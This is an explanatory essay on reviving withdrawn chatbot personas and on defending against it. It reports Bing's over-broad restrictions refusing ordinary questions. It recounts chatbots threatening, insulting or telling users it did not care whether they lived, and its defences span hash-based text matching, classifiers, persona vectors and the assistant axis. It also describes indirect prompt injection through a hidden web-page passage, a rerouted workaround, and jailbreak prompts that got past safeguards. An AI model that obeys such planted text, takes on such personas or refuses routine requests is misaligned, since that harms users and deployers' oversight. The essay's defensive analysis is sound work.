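# Blocking the Return of Withdrawn AI Personas: Detection, Refusal and Their Costs

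## What a persona is, and how pasted text brings one back

A persona is a consistent character that a language model presents across its replies, made up of its name, voice, attitudes and claims about itself. ChatGPT's everyday manner is a persona, and so is a pirate that a user asks it to play. The deployer (the company that offers a model to the public and decides what it may do) sometimes withdraws a persona, either by suppressing a character that insults people or by retiring the whole model behind it. Users still have their saved conversations, and if someone pastes enough of an old transcript into a current model, the model can take up the old character more or less faithfully. Getting a model to do this is called persona revival.

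The best-known example is Sydney, a character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot presented in February 2023. Microsoft restricted it ten days after launch, but by the end of April a web page had brought it back.

Deployers can respond to revival in three broad ways. They can try to recognise and refuse the text that triggers it, change the model so that the character is hard to enact, or let people carry old characters forward and step in only when one does harm. Which response makes sense depends on how much damage a revived persona does, whether a matching system can keep up as people reword the text, and how much harm it does to block the wrong conversations. It also depends on why a transcript of a finished conversation affects a model at all.

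### Why a transcript can restore a character

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers first train it on a huge collection of books, news, code and forum threads, a phase called pre-training. To predict such material well, the model needs some grasp of who is speaking. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, give the example of a short story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A program can't continue that story sensibly without representing what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. The researchers compare the trained model to an author with a vast cast of real people, fictional characters, and real and imagined AI systems.

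Such a model is not yet a helpful assistant. One early way to turn it into one, which Marks and colleagues credit to Askell and others in 2021, was to place fourteen sample conversations featuring a helpful assistant before a new user's question. The most likely continuation was another helpful answer, so the transcripts were enough to produce the assistant persona without changing the model. Persona revival works in much the same way, using different transcripts.

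In the second phase, post-training, developers adjust the model's parameters on dialogues between a user and an assistant, rewarding helpful and accurate replies and penalising bad ones. According to the persona selection model, this refines one character, the Assistant, and makes it the default, so users who chat with the product are mostly dealing with that character. On this account, the model can still produce the other characters, and context can elicit them.

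Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and others, who found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists before post-training. Certain conversations, including emotional ones, move a model away from the assistant end of it, and the model's replies then become less assistant-like. Marks and colleagues also cite research on persona vectors, which are similar directions for single traits such as sycophancy. Examples in the prompt can raise or lower activity along these directions, much as training can. Models also tend to continue text consistently. If a reply opens by agreeing to a harmful request, the most likely continuation keeps agreeing, and many jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions) exploit this. A long transcript presumably works in a similar way, since after hundreds of lines in one voice,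 the most probable next line is in that voice.

This account is provisional. Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea is original and say they are unsure how complete it is. The rival views they describe range from one in which the model has no aims of its own and merely runs the characters, like an operating system, to one in which it has its own aims and uses the Assistant as a mask. Some of their observations count against the simplest version, in which a post-trained model still only predicts text. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on producing anthrax, with no dialogue or assistant in it, the model changed the subject every time. Something from post-training had spread beyond the Assistant character. A model can therefore take on an old persona's name and temper without necessarily losing everything its developer trained into it. Their evidence concerns personas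 in general, so applying it to withdrawn ones takes a short inference.

Marks and colleagues point out that text about earlier chatbots ends up in the training data of later ones and appears to shape the characters they present. This makes a persona harder to withdraw. The press wrote about Sydney at length, so the training data of later models probably includes descriptions of the character. If it does, a user may need only a few words to evoke Sydney.

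### The routes by which old text reaches a model

A deployed chatbot receives more than the words its user types. In February 2024, Microsoft listed four inputs that went together to the model behind Copilot, formerly the Bing chatbot: the user's prompt, the recent conversation, the top web search results, and a "metaprompt" of Microsoft's standing instructions. Microsoft fully controlled only the metaprompt, and any of the other three inputs could introduce a persona.

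People who want a character to survive from one chat to the next have worked out most of the possibilities for themselves. In 2025 a number of them compared methods on OpenAI's community forum, in a thread titled *How do your AI companions "come back" in new Chats?* Their methods, together with one that needs no effort from the user, come to roughly this list:

- A user pastes an old transcript into a new chat, or uploads it. One participant advised saving the entire thread as a PDF and posting that.
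- A user enters a seed, a short prompt written to call up a type of persona. It may contain none of the old wording. One participant opened each session with a ritual, to which the chatbot was supposed to respond by requesting a password.
- A user keeps a persona file: a saved collection of transcripts, memories and instructions meant to restore one particular persona. Some users call such a file a spore. The participant with the ritual also kept a "codex" that set out the character's identity, core values and oaths of loyalty.
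- The product supplies the text itself. ChatGPT has custom instructions and a memory feature, and both feed stored notes into new conversations. A participant who wanted more than this used an outside database.
- The model reads a web page or document that contains the text. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection when the text is there to redirect the model, and the user may have no idea that it is there.

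One of the more technical participants pointed out that none of the methods alter the model itself. A new conversation starts from the default character, and whatever seems to persist is text that someone or something has sent again. A deployer can therefore screen for old personas by filtering the model's input. However, the methods differ greatly in how much of the original wording they carry. A pasted transcript has pages of it, while a seed may have none, so a system that looks for known text may catch the transcript but miss the seed.

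### The same model, or a new one imitating the old

People say a persona is "back" in two different situations. In the first, the old model still runs, and its deployer has only suppressed the character with a filter, a limit or further training. Text that gets round the suppression draws out behaviour that the same system used to produce unprompted. In the second, the old model is gone, and a different one reads the transcripts and imitates them. Where the transcripts don't show how the character would respond, the new model falls back on its own tendencies, so the copy is approximate. Its quality depends on how much text there is and how capable the new model is. Marks and colleagues likewise say that a model's abilities limit any character it plays.

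Users notice the difference, or believe they do. One participant in the *How do your AI companions "come back" in new Chats?* thread complained that a "functional voice" had replaced several companions and merely imitated them. They later reported that the real ones had returned, one by one, after they simply kept writing to them. But continuing to write in the old manner would steer any model back toward the old style, so a user can't tell from the replies alone whether a suppressed character has resurfaced or a newer system is imitating it convincingly.

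A deployer can tell the original model from another model playing its character, and has reason to care about the difference. While the old model runs, the deployer can study and change the behaviour of a specific trained system. After retirement, the character exists only in text, much of it on other people's computers, and in the ability of any capable model to play a part.

### Sydney, from launch to suppression

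The name Sydney is older than the public Bing chatbot that made it famous. A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo, in *Sydney, We Barely Knew You*, that it was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which the company had begun testing more than a year before. Reports of the chatbot's rudeness also predate the public version. In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) drew attention to a complaint that a user in India posted on a Microsoft forum on November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. The user described a new Bing chat mode that was rude, argumentative and contemptuous of feedback. If the public version ran on a newer model than the early tests did, as the spokesperson's wording suggests, the name had already survived at least one change of model before most people heard it.

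Microsoft launched the new Bing on February 7, 2023, as a limited preview with a waiting list (Microsoft, 2023). Willison recounted that one early tester asked where the latest *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot answered that the film was not out yet and gave its release date as December 2022, then confirmed that the current date was February 12, 2023. Fortune (2023) quoted another exchange, which ended with the chatbot telling the user to apologise or come back with "a better attitude". O'Brien's Associated Press article *Is Bing too belligerent?* described insults about users' looks, threats to their reputations and comparisons to Hitler.

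The best-remembered conversation was Kevin Roose's, which The New York Times published on February 16, according to the timeline in Willison (2024), *Notes from Bing Chat*. The chatbot declared love for the columnist and insisted that he was not happily married. Roose had also asked whether it had a "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a person that stays hidden. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot replied that it wanted to be free, to be alive, to ignore the Bing team and to escape the chat window. It is hard to say how much of this was Sydney and how much was a text predictor giving a suitable answer to a question about hidden desires. On the persona selection account, there may be no sharp line between the two.

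Microsoft gave its own explanation on February 15 in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It wrote that in sessions of fifteen or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its "designed tone". The company suspected that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Marks and colleagues would make a similar argument three years later, that the text already in the conversation shapes the character that answers. Microsoft added that such replies took a lot of prompting and that most people would never encounter them. The *Avatar* exchange began with an ordinary question about a film, though Microsoft's claim may well have been true of the most dramatic transcripts.

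Two days later, in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft capped conversations at five turns (a turn being one question and one reply) and each user at fifty turns a day. Users had to clear the context after every session so that nothing carried over. Microsoft justified the caps with data showing that the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations ran to fifty or more messages. Testers noticed another rule that the post did not mention. The chatbot would no longer discuss itself, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*.

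Davey Alba, a Bloomberg reporter, ran into that rule on February 22. According to Alba's account in The Star's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about 'feelings'* (2023), Bing suggested several follow-up questions, including one that asked how it felt about being a search engine. When Alba clicked on it, Bing ended the conversation. When Alba asked to use the name Sydney, the chatbot replied that it had "nothing to tell you about Sydney" and said goodbye. The mechanism, whatever it was, was crude enough to block a question that Bing itself had suggested. This is an early and fairly clear example of over-blocking, in which a false alarm or an overly broad rule stops legitimate use.

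Users were unhappy for different reasons. Tangermann, in *Microsoft Has "Lobotomized" Its Rebellious Bing AI*, found that the chatbot now politely refused to continue when given practically any query beyond mundane fact-checking, and collected complaints from others. A New Scientist editor called the restricted version useless, a developer said the caps made it hard to work through complex coding problems, and someone else found the answers too short even after asking for detail. None of these people had asked for Sydney, but Gizmodo described Reddit users who were prompting the chatbot for any sign that the character was still there. Within days Microsoft began to loosen the restrictions. Many testers wanted longer chats back, the company wrote in *The new Bing and Edge*, and it raised the limits to six turns a session and sixty chats a day, with plans to raise the daily limit to a hundred.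 It also planned a setting for choosing between precise replies and more creative, chatty ones.

The turn cap stopped a character from building up over a long conversation, which was the problem Microsoft had diagnosed, but it did not stop users from reviving one by pasting in text all at once.

### Sydney's return, and the Copilot episode

At the end of April 2023, the entrepreneur Cristiano Giardina launched a website called Bring Sydney Back. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT could be a security nightmare waiting to happen*, the site relied on a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that let Bing's chatbot read whatever page was open. Giardina put a 160-word passage on his page where human visitors would hardly notice it, and a chatbot that read it took on the Sydney persona. The revived persona proposed marriage to Giardina and said it wanted to be human. Giardina said he wanted to draw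 attention to indirect prompt injection and show people what an unconstrained chatbot was like. The site had more than a thousand visitors on its first day.

The web page stopped working in the middle of May. TechRadar supposed that Microsoft had noticed, but didn't say what the company changed. Giardina then put a prompt into a Word document, hosted it on Microsoft's own cloud service, and brought Sydney back. A single incident doesn't settle much, and it isn't clear whether the document used the same words as the web page. If it did, Microsoft had probably blocked one route without screening the text. If the words were new, whatever had stopped the page failed to catch a variant. Either way, one person found a workaround with very little effort. A 160-word prompt, far shorter than any transcript of Sydney's conversations, was enough because the chatbot was still the Bing chatbot, only three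 months later. This looks like a suppressed persona resurfacing in much the same system, rather than a different system imitating it.

The episode of February 2024 is harder to classify. Users of Copilot, the renamed Bing chatbot, posted replies in which it called itself SupremacyAGI, demanded worship and threatened people with surveillance and armies of drones. The prompt that produced these replies had circulated on Reddit for at least a month, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft says its Copilot AI was exploited into demanding humans worship it*. Benzinga's *Microsoft's Sydney AI Makes A Comeback?* reported that many users decided this was Sydney and that some wanted Microsoft to keep it. The likeness is loose, since Sydney sulked, argued and professed love, while SupremacyAGI was a stock tyrant from science fiction. Marks and colleagues note that models draw on fictional AIs when they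 fill in an AI character. In one of their tests, Claude Opus 4 was given an opening about its "secret goal" and completed it with making paperclips, a standard example from stories of AI takeover. A prompt that hints at a machine overlord can therefore bring out such a character without including anything Sydney wrote.

Other Copilot replies from the same weeks involved no overlord. Davalos and Bass (2024), in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, described a user who claimed to have PTSD and asked for replies without emojis because they caused "extreme pain". Copilot kept using emojis, then told the user that it did not care whether they lived or died. Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked about suicide and got an answer that was encouraging at first but then suggested that Fraser might have nothing to live for.

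Microsoft first told reporters that the SupremacyAGI behaviour was "an exploit, not a feature". In a fuller statement to Bloomberg, it said that the behaviour came from a small number of prompts deliberately crafted to get past its safeguards, and that it had strengthened its safety filters to help the system "detect and block these types of prompts". That explanation fits the text on Reddit reasonably well. But Fraser denied having done anything sneaky, and the published question was a plain one, so a filter that looks for crafted prompts would not have caught it.

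Microsoft fixed SupremacyAGI quickly. When Benzinga tried it, Copilot acknowledged the name and asked the tester not to use it. A month later, in March 2024, Microsoft announced new defences against indirect prompt injection, the method behind Bring Sydney Back. Sarah Bird, Microsoft's chief product officer for responsible AI, told Fortune (2024) that the defences were designed to detect suspicious inputs and block them in real time. The company had already limited the length of conversations in February 2023.

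## The case for recognising and refusing known persona text

A deployer trying to keep Sydney from coming back has an advantage over one trying to stop jailbreaks in general, because it already has the text. A general jailbreak filter has to classify prompts that nobody has seen before, in a fraction of a second. For a withdrawn persona, staff can read the whole transcript and take their time deciding what to reject. They only have to do this once, and the filter then checks whether a prompt contains what they rejected.

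People also tend to use the same text. Anyone who wanted to try the SupremacyAGI prompt could copy it from Reddit, and people have little reason to write a new prompt for a famous character when they can find a working one online. If most attempts use near-identical copies, a short list could stop most of them. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have published a count of how people attempt revivals. Microsoft had a similar reason for developing PhotoDNA, its system for recognising images of child sexual abuse, which it began in 2009 because many of the same pictures kept circulating.

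A list is also quick to change, since adding an entry takes far less time than retraining a model and testing the result. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faced criticism because its new model Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The company edited the system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, and noted there that a fix to the model itself was "in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). A block on known text can likewise serve as a temporary measure until a model is retrained.

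Finally, a match leaves a record. The deployer can look up which entry triggered a refusal, who added it and how close the match was, and can delete the entry if it was a mistake. It is much harder to find out why a model declined a request on its own judgement.

### How platforms match known content

Platforms that screen for known images usually compare hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each file. With a cryptographic hash such as MD5, any edit to the file produces a completely different fingerprint. Thorley (2023) explains in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* that this gives very high precision (what the system flags is what it was looking for) but low recall (it misses every altered copy).

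People who trade abuse images exploited this by resizing a picture or putting a small mark on it. PhotoDNA addresses this with a perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. The program converts the picture to greyscale, lays a grid over it and computes a number for each square, and these numbers form the hash. *Perceptual hashing technology*, by the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simplified version in which each part of a picture becomes a 0 or a 1 depending on whether it is brighter or darker than average. Adding a small logo in one corner may change a digit or two and leave the rest the same. Companies can use both kinds of hash together, and Microsoft's *How we use Technology to detect harmful content* describes running MD5 alongside PhotoDNA.

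Facebook, now Meta, released its own perceptual hash for photographs, PDQ, in August 2019. A programmer's reimplementation, pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), lists the steps. The program shrinks the picture, converts it to greyscale and smooths it down to 64 by 64 points. It then describes the result as a sum of waves and keeps the strengths of a 16-by-16 block of the broadest ones. Each of those 256 values becomes a 1 if it is above the median and a 0 otherwise.

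To compare two pictures, a program counts the positions at which their hashes differ, which is called the Hamming distance. Two unrelated pictures should differ at about 128 of the 256 positions. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) gives the developers' advice that a distance of 30 or less is a confident match. If the digits were coin tosses, 30 would be about twelve standard deviations below the average, and two unrelated pictures would practically never match by chance. Real pictures are less random. Passport photos, for example, all show a head and shoulders against a plain background.

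Dalins and colleagues, who worked with the Australian Federal Police, tested the image-hashing algorithm PDQ on 225,887 images from ten police investigations. When they converted the images to other file formats, 99.96% still matched the originals, and almost 95% kept exactly the same hash. PDQ did much worse when they cropped or rotated the images. On a laptop, it hashed most images in about 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for MD5.

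Such lists can grow very large. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* gives a figure of 317,101 new images and videos for that year alone. They are also more useful when companies share them. Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, described how Facebook removes a piece of terrorist propaganda, hashes it and passes the hash on so that other companies can take down the same item. Facebook does this through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit organisation whose members are technology companies. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), its database works like this:

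1. A member company identifies terrorist or violent extremist material on its platform.
2. The company computes a hash of the material.
3. If the material meets GIFCT's written criteria, the hash goes into the shared database, without any user's data.
4. When someone uploads a file to a second member's platform, that platform hashes the file and checks it against the database.
5. If the hashes match, the second platform sends the file to a human reviewer, who confirms the match, and the platform then acts under its own rules.

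Each company decides for itself what to do about a match, so adding a hash does not remove anything from another company's platform. Kik, a chat network, used PhotoDNA to check profile pictures during upload and could immediately remove an illegal picture, report it to the police and close the account. It could act that quickly because an image of child abuse is illegal whoever uploads it, whereas a Sydney transcript is not illegal and the person pasting it may be a journalist or a student.

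At the end of 2025, GIFCT's database held about 2.4 million hashes, which described only about 408,000 distinct items. Almost 120,000 of the hashes were labelled with a single attack, in Udaipur, India, in 2022. Hashes outnumber items for at least two likely reasons. Companies run several algorithms on the same file, and an altered copy can get its own entry. To the extent that altered copies explain the difference, they weaken the assumption that famous material circulates in nearly identical copies.

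The database also gives some idea of how auditing works in practice. Members can record whether they agree with a hash and its labels, and a company can withdraw an entry when the context changes or when it no longer holds the original. By the end of 2025, only about 2% of hashes had any such feedback, and the vast majority of it was in agreement.

### Manifestos, the nearest precedent for text

For its first few years GIFCT's database covered only images and videos. GIFCT (2021) gave two reasons for leaving out the manifestos of far-right attackers. The founding companies had agreed to cover only organisations under United Nations sanctions, which excluded the attackers' writings. The database also could not handle PDFs, the usual format for manifestos.

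GIFCT then changed its criteria and its technology. Under GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022), a document from outside the sanctions list can qualify if it comes from a non-government source, carries an identifying mark such as a slogan or logo, has an ideology based on hatred of a protected group, and calls for violence. GIFCT worked with outside experts to choose the manifestos. Thorley, who was GIFCT's director of technology, says the organisation extracts the text from each PDF and hashes it with TLSH, which gives similar texts similar hashes. A new font or cover picture should therefore make little difference to the hash.

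The resulting list had about 200 distinct texts in both March 2023 and at the end of 2025, while the number of distinct images rose from roughly 280,000 to 329,000. Perhaps 200 documents cover most of the problem as GIFCT defines it, or members have put little work into adding more. The first explanation would strengthen the case for matching persona text, because there are far fewer famous withdrawn personas than terrorist manifestos, and a deployer could review every entry by hand.

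However, people who spread a manifesto usually want the document in its author's words, whereas people who revive Sydney can use any wording that produces the character, so they have much less reason to leave the text intact.

One company's block does little if its competitors' chatbots accept the same text, but sharing a list would also be harder. GIFCT could start from the UN's list, whereas there is no agreed list of harmful personas, and a character that embarrasses one deployer may be a selling point for another. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, and the membership now includes five AI services, but GIFCT does not name Anthropic among the companies using the database or preparing to. Transcripts also contain the user's private messages. GIFCT says nobody can reconstruct the original material from a hash, but Thorley was more cautious and mentioned signs that AI systems could reverse some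 hashing algorithms.

### A matcher for transcripts

A deployer could build the equivalent for transcripts from standard parts. It would probably check everything that reaches the model in layers, starting with the one that takes the least computation.

The first layer is an exact hash. Before computing it, the program would convert the text to lowercase and remove punctuation, line breaks and the timestamps that chat software adds. Otherwise, the same transcript copied from a PDF and from a web page would produce two different hashes. This layer catches people who paste a listed passage unchanged, and any text that matches is almost certainly that passage.

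A second layer compares overlapping word sequences, so that a small edit no longer hides a copy. For example, the invented line "You may close this window but I will still remember your name", written in Sydney's manner, contains ten three-word sequences, from "You may close" to "remember your name". If someone changes "window" to "chat", three of these sequences are replaced and seven survive. The two versions then share seven of their thirteen distinct sequences, which gives them a Jaccard similarity of 7 divided by 13, or about 0.54.

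Changing a single word lowers the score to 0.54 because the line is very short. If someone changes one word in the middle of a 1,000-word transcript with no repeated sequences, the two versions share 995 of 1,001 distinct sequences, and the score is 0.99. Long transcripts are therefore much easier to recognise than short prompts. A full paraphrase can defeat the method at any length. "Shutting the tab won't make me forget what you are called" makes roughly the same threat as the original line but scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with it.

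Excerpts can score low even when they are copied word for word. If a user copies 200 words from a 2,000-word transcript, the two texts share 198 sequences out of 1,998, and the score is only 0.10. The deployer can solve this by cutting each listed transcript into short, overlapping passages beforehand and comparing passages.

MinHash, a method that the computer scientist Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s to find near-duplicate web pages, avoids the slow work of comparing every sequence in every prompt with every sequence on the list. A function turns each three-word sequence into an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. In the example, each of the thirteen distinct sequences is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall. The two texts have the same minimum exactly when one of the seven shared sequences produces it, so the chance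 that their minimums agree is 7 in 13, which is the similarity. Repeating this with 128 different functions and counting the agreements gives an estimate that is typically within about 0.04 of the true figure. The deployer has to store only 128 numbers for each passage, however long it is.

The third layer is meant to catch paraphrases. A language model can turn a passage into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A paraphrase would probably be close to the original line, but so might a line from a novel about a possessive computer or a newspaper's description of what Sydney said. The deployer has to choose how close counts as a match, as with PDQ's threshold of 30, but embeddings probably won't separate unrelated conversations as clearly as PDQ separates unrelated photographs.

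The last layer is a classifier, a model that scores whether a text belongs to a category, even if it has never seen that text. The deployer would train it on conversations with the withdrawn persona and on a wide range of other material, which needs to include fiction, journalism about the persona and harmless role-play. Otherwise, the classifier may learn to flag those too. The deployer can also run it on the chatbot's replies, which will sound like Sydney if a seed has worked.

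By this stage the filter has lost much of what made known-text matching attractive. A classifier's score cannot be traced to a listed passage that a reviewer once rejected, so the company is again automatically judging text that nobody has read. The original argument supports the first two layers well but the last two only weakly, even though only those two could catch a paraphrase or a seed.

For that reason, the layers should probably trigger different responses. Under GIFCT's procedure, a person reviews a match before the platform acts, but a chatbot has to answer within seconds. A deployer might refuse when a prompt contains a long verbatim passage, and respond more mildly when only the classifier flags it, such as by reminding the model of its usual character or saving the case for later review.

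### What deployers have built so far

No company appears to have published a system that matches persona transcripts, though a company may be running one privately. Microsoft, for example, did not explain how it recognised the prompts it blocked after the SupremacyAGI episode.

Some parts of a persona filter are already on sale. Microsoft's *Use the custom categories (rapid) API (preview)* describes a service that lets business customers define an "incident" with a few examples of text and then detects similar content. A slower version trains a custom model on the customer's own sample data, which can take several hours. Microsoft says another product in the same family recognises existing copyrighted text, and another looks for jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection. A deployer could presumably enter a few Sydney passages as an incident and have a rough persona filter the same day, though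 how well it would work is unknown.

Character.AI, where users create and share chatbots, has a simpler job in one respect, because each character has its own entry that the company can delete without having to recognise the character inside a conversation. The company told Futurism that it does "proactive detection and moderation" of user-created characters. After characters from *Harry Potter*, *Game of Thrones* and *Looney Tunes* vanished from the site, the company confirmed that it had removed a group of characters for violating copyright law or its own policies.

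Its checks still missed bots that a search for one name would have found. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide minutes after talking to a chatbot on the platform. In March 2025 his mother discovered that the site was hosting a bot based on him, and her lawyers told Fortune (2025) that a simple search of the app turned up several more. Three of the bots, all with his name and picture, were gone by the time the article appeared, but another was still up. The checks probably failed more because nobody had put his name on a list than because of limits in the matching technology.

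OpenAI has targeted behaviour rather than text. Its newer models have guardrails that look for potential health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship some users had formed with GPT-4o, Fortune (2026) reported. Such guardrails could affect a revived GPT-4o companion whether its user pasted an old transcript or wrote a new prompt. They would also affect people who had grown attached to a character that no company had withdrawn.

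### Grok's surname

The best-documented attempt to stop a chatbot from taking on an unwanted identity did not involve matching text either. It followed an update to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025. xAI later said the update had mistakenly restored old instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the instructions were to reply "just like a human", match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and not fear offending people who are politically correct. xAI concluded that these instructions had made Grok go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

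The next day Grok praised Hitler, produced antisemitic stereotypes and called itself MechaHitler, after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*. The update was live for sixteen hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company deleted the old instructions and apologised. The Grok account also announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). That sounds like a filter on the chatbot's output, but the announcement gave no details.

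The name came back within days on a newer model, Grok 4 Heavy. On July 13, users asked the model to reply with only its surname, and TechIssuesToday (2025) collected their posts. Riley Goodside got "Hitler" in five separate chats, and another user who asked for a first name got "Adolf". Some users got "Smith", "4" or "none" instead.

xAI explained the answer on July 15, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Grok has no surname, so when someone asked for one, the model searched the web. There it found a viral meme about having called itself MechaHitler, and it took its answer from that. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, had described a similar habit four days earlier. When users asked the model for its opinion on the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched for Musk's views, and in one reported case it searched for positions that Grok itself had taken in the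 past. The surname problem then began to feed itself. One user's screenshot of the model's reasoning cited recent posts reporting that Grok 4 Heavy answered "Hitler" when asked for its surname.

This persona revival was very limited. The model took up a name, but nothing in these reports shows it taking up the attitudes that went with the name on July 8. TechIssuesToday also found screenshots of other companies' models and an older Grok giving the same answer, so the web search may not be the whole explanation. Still, nobody had to paste a transcript or write a seed. A new model with a search tool found what people had written about a character that a deployer had withdrawn.

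xAI responded by adding a rule to the system prompt. For questions about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences, it read, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". The model was to present the identity it already knew and avoid searching, and xAI later appended the words "even when asked". A separate addition told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". In other words, xAI instructed its new model not to inherit the opinions of its predecessors.

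The rule treats text as untrustworthy based on its source, not its wording. It contains no list of forbidden names or passages, so xAI does not have to update it whenever someone invents a new name for the chatbot. It applies equally to the MechaHitler meme, a flattering joke about Grok and an accurate newspaper profile. A text matcher would have needed an entry for "MechaHitler", a word that by July 13 also appeared in ordinary news coverage. A filter loose enough to catch every version of the meme could easily have blocked NPR's article about it.

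But xAI's rule is also broad. If a user asks Grok what it did on July 8, the best answers are in press reports, which the rule bars the model from trusting. The rule may also not cover transcripts that users paste into the chat, where a matcher would be most useful, because on a plain reading these are not third-party sources on the web or X. And a matcher can stop a passage before the model reads it, whereas xAI's rule works only if the model follows it.

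## The case for changing the model instead of screening the text

A model that takes on Sydney's character will answer questions Sydney was never asked, in sentences that aren't on any blocklist. It might give a sulky reply to a question about a tax form, or declare its love for a user who asked for a recipe. People recognise Sydney in such replies by the way it answers, and no collection of old passages captures all of that. On this view, the remedy is to change the model, because one change might work against a pasted transcript, a paraphrase of it and a seed.

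Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, with Sydney as one of their examples. They add that anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filter, whereas a change to the parameters is included in the download.

Developers can intervene while the model is running, after they have trained it, or before training begins.

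### Measuring a trait inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a persona vector is a direction in that space. Runjin Chen and others introduced persona vectors in 2025 for traits such as sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with whatever they say), making up facts, and malice.

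To find the vector for sycophancy, researchers ask a model the same questions under two instructions, one to flatter and one to be candid. They average the activations over each set of replies, then subtract the candid average from the flattering one. Because the questions are the same, their subject matter mostly cancels out, leaving roughly the difference between flattering someone and not.

A deployer could measure how far the current activations lie along the vector and monitor that number during a conversation. A transcript full of flattery should raise it whatever words the transcript uses. The vector may itself combine several components. Marks and colleagues report that the one for "evil" breaks down into finer components, including psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

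The vector also works as a lever, which researchers call steering. *Persona Matters* (2026) gives the usual formula:

new activations = old activations + α × persona vector

A positive steering coefficient α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. Steering too strongly makes the model write nonsense, so a test has to measure both the trait and the coherence of the answers. In the standard procedure, which *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) follows, the steered model answers each of 20 questions ten times. One AI judge scores the trait and another scores coherence.

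A steered model can lose ability while still writing coherent text. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) covers four models and seven behaviours, each pushed up and down, for a total of 56 cases. In each case, the researchers looked for a push that changed the behaviour without lowering scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by more than a set amount. When they allowed a loss of only 1%, they found no acceptable push in 32 cases. At 3% this happened once, and at 5% never. They counted statistical uncertainty against steering, which partly explains the strict results, but a deployer with a popular product would probably do the same.

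On the two models tested in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), no steering method offered a better trade-off between effect and side effects than an ordinary prompt requesting the behaviour. A system prompt might therefore work as well as steering, at least when the conversation contains nothing that counteracts it, such as a pasted transcript.

Persona vectors seem more dependable for measuring traits than for changing them. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites one study that reached this conclusion for personality traits, and another that found the directions for different traits overlap, so pushing on one is likely to disturb others. Li and colleagues found an extreme case in Gemma-4-12B. At one layer, the vector for making up facts perfectly separated 30 prompts that requested invention from 30 that requested honesty, but pushing against it lowered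 the trait only from 96.8 to 95.3 out of 100.

### The assistant axis

A deployer who used a separate vector for every withdrawn character would have another list to maintain. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses only one direction, which tracks how assistant-like the current character is.

The researchers started with 275 roles, ranging from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan. Three open-weight models played each role under five system prompts and answered 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role from each model. The researchers used an AI judge to discard replies in which the model had not taken on the role. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average of all the roles from the average for the model's ordinary replies to get the assistant axis. They also ran a standard statistical analysis to find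 the direction along which the roles differ most, without specifying which end should be the assistant. That direction was close to the assistant axis, and the roles lined up along it in much the same order in all three models.

To measure drift, the researchers had other AI models play users in a hundred conversations on each of four subjects, with up to fifteen turns per conversation. They recorded where each reply fell on the axis. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

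The latest user message predicted the position of the next reply fairly well, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation, but it was a poor predictor of how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If this holds for persona revival, a single long paste could shift a model at once, without the slow build-up that Microsoft's turn cap prevented, and an ordinary request might shift it back. Ordinary requests had a similar effect in one test, where Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker who helps with insider trading. The model readily gave unethical advice at first. After a run of ordinary how-to questions, it had returned to the assistant's usual range, and it refused about half the time when the user asked for help with a fake passport.

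Distance from the assistant is only a moderate guide to harm. Models that had moved further from it on the first turn were more likely to answer a harmful question on the second, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis can show that a model has left its usual character, but not whether the new one is dangerous.

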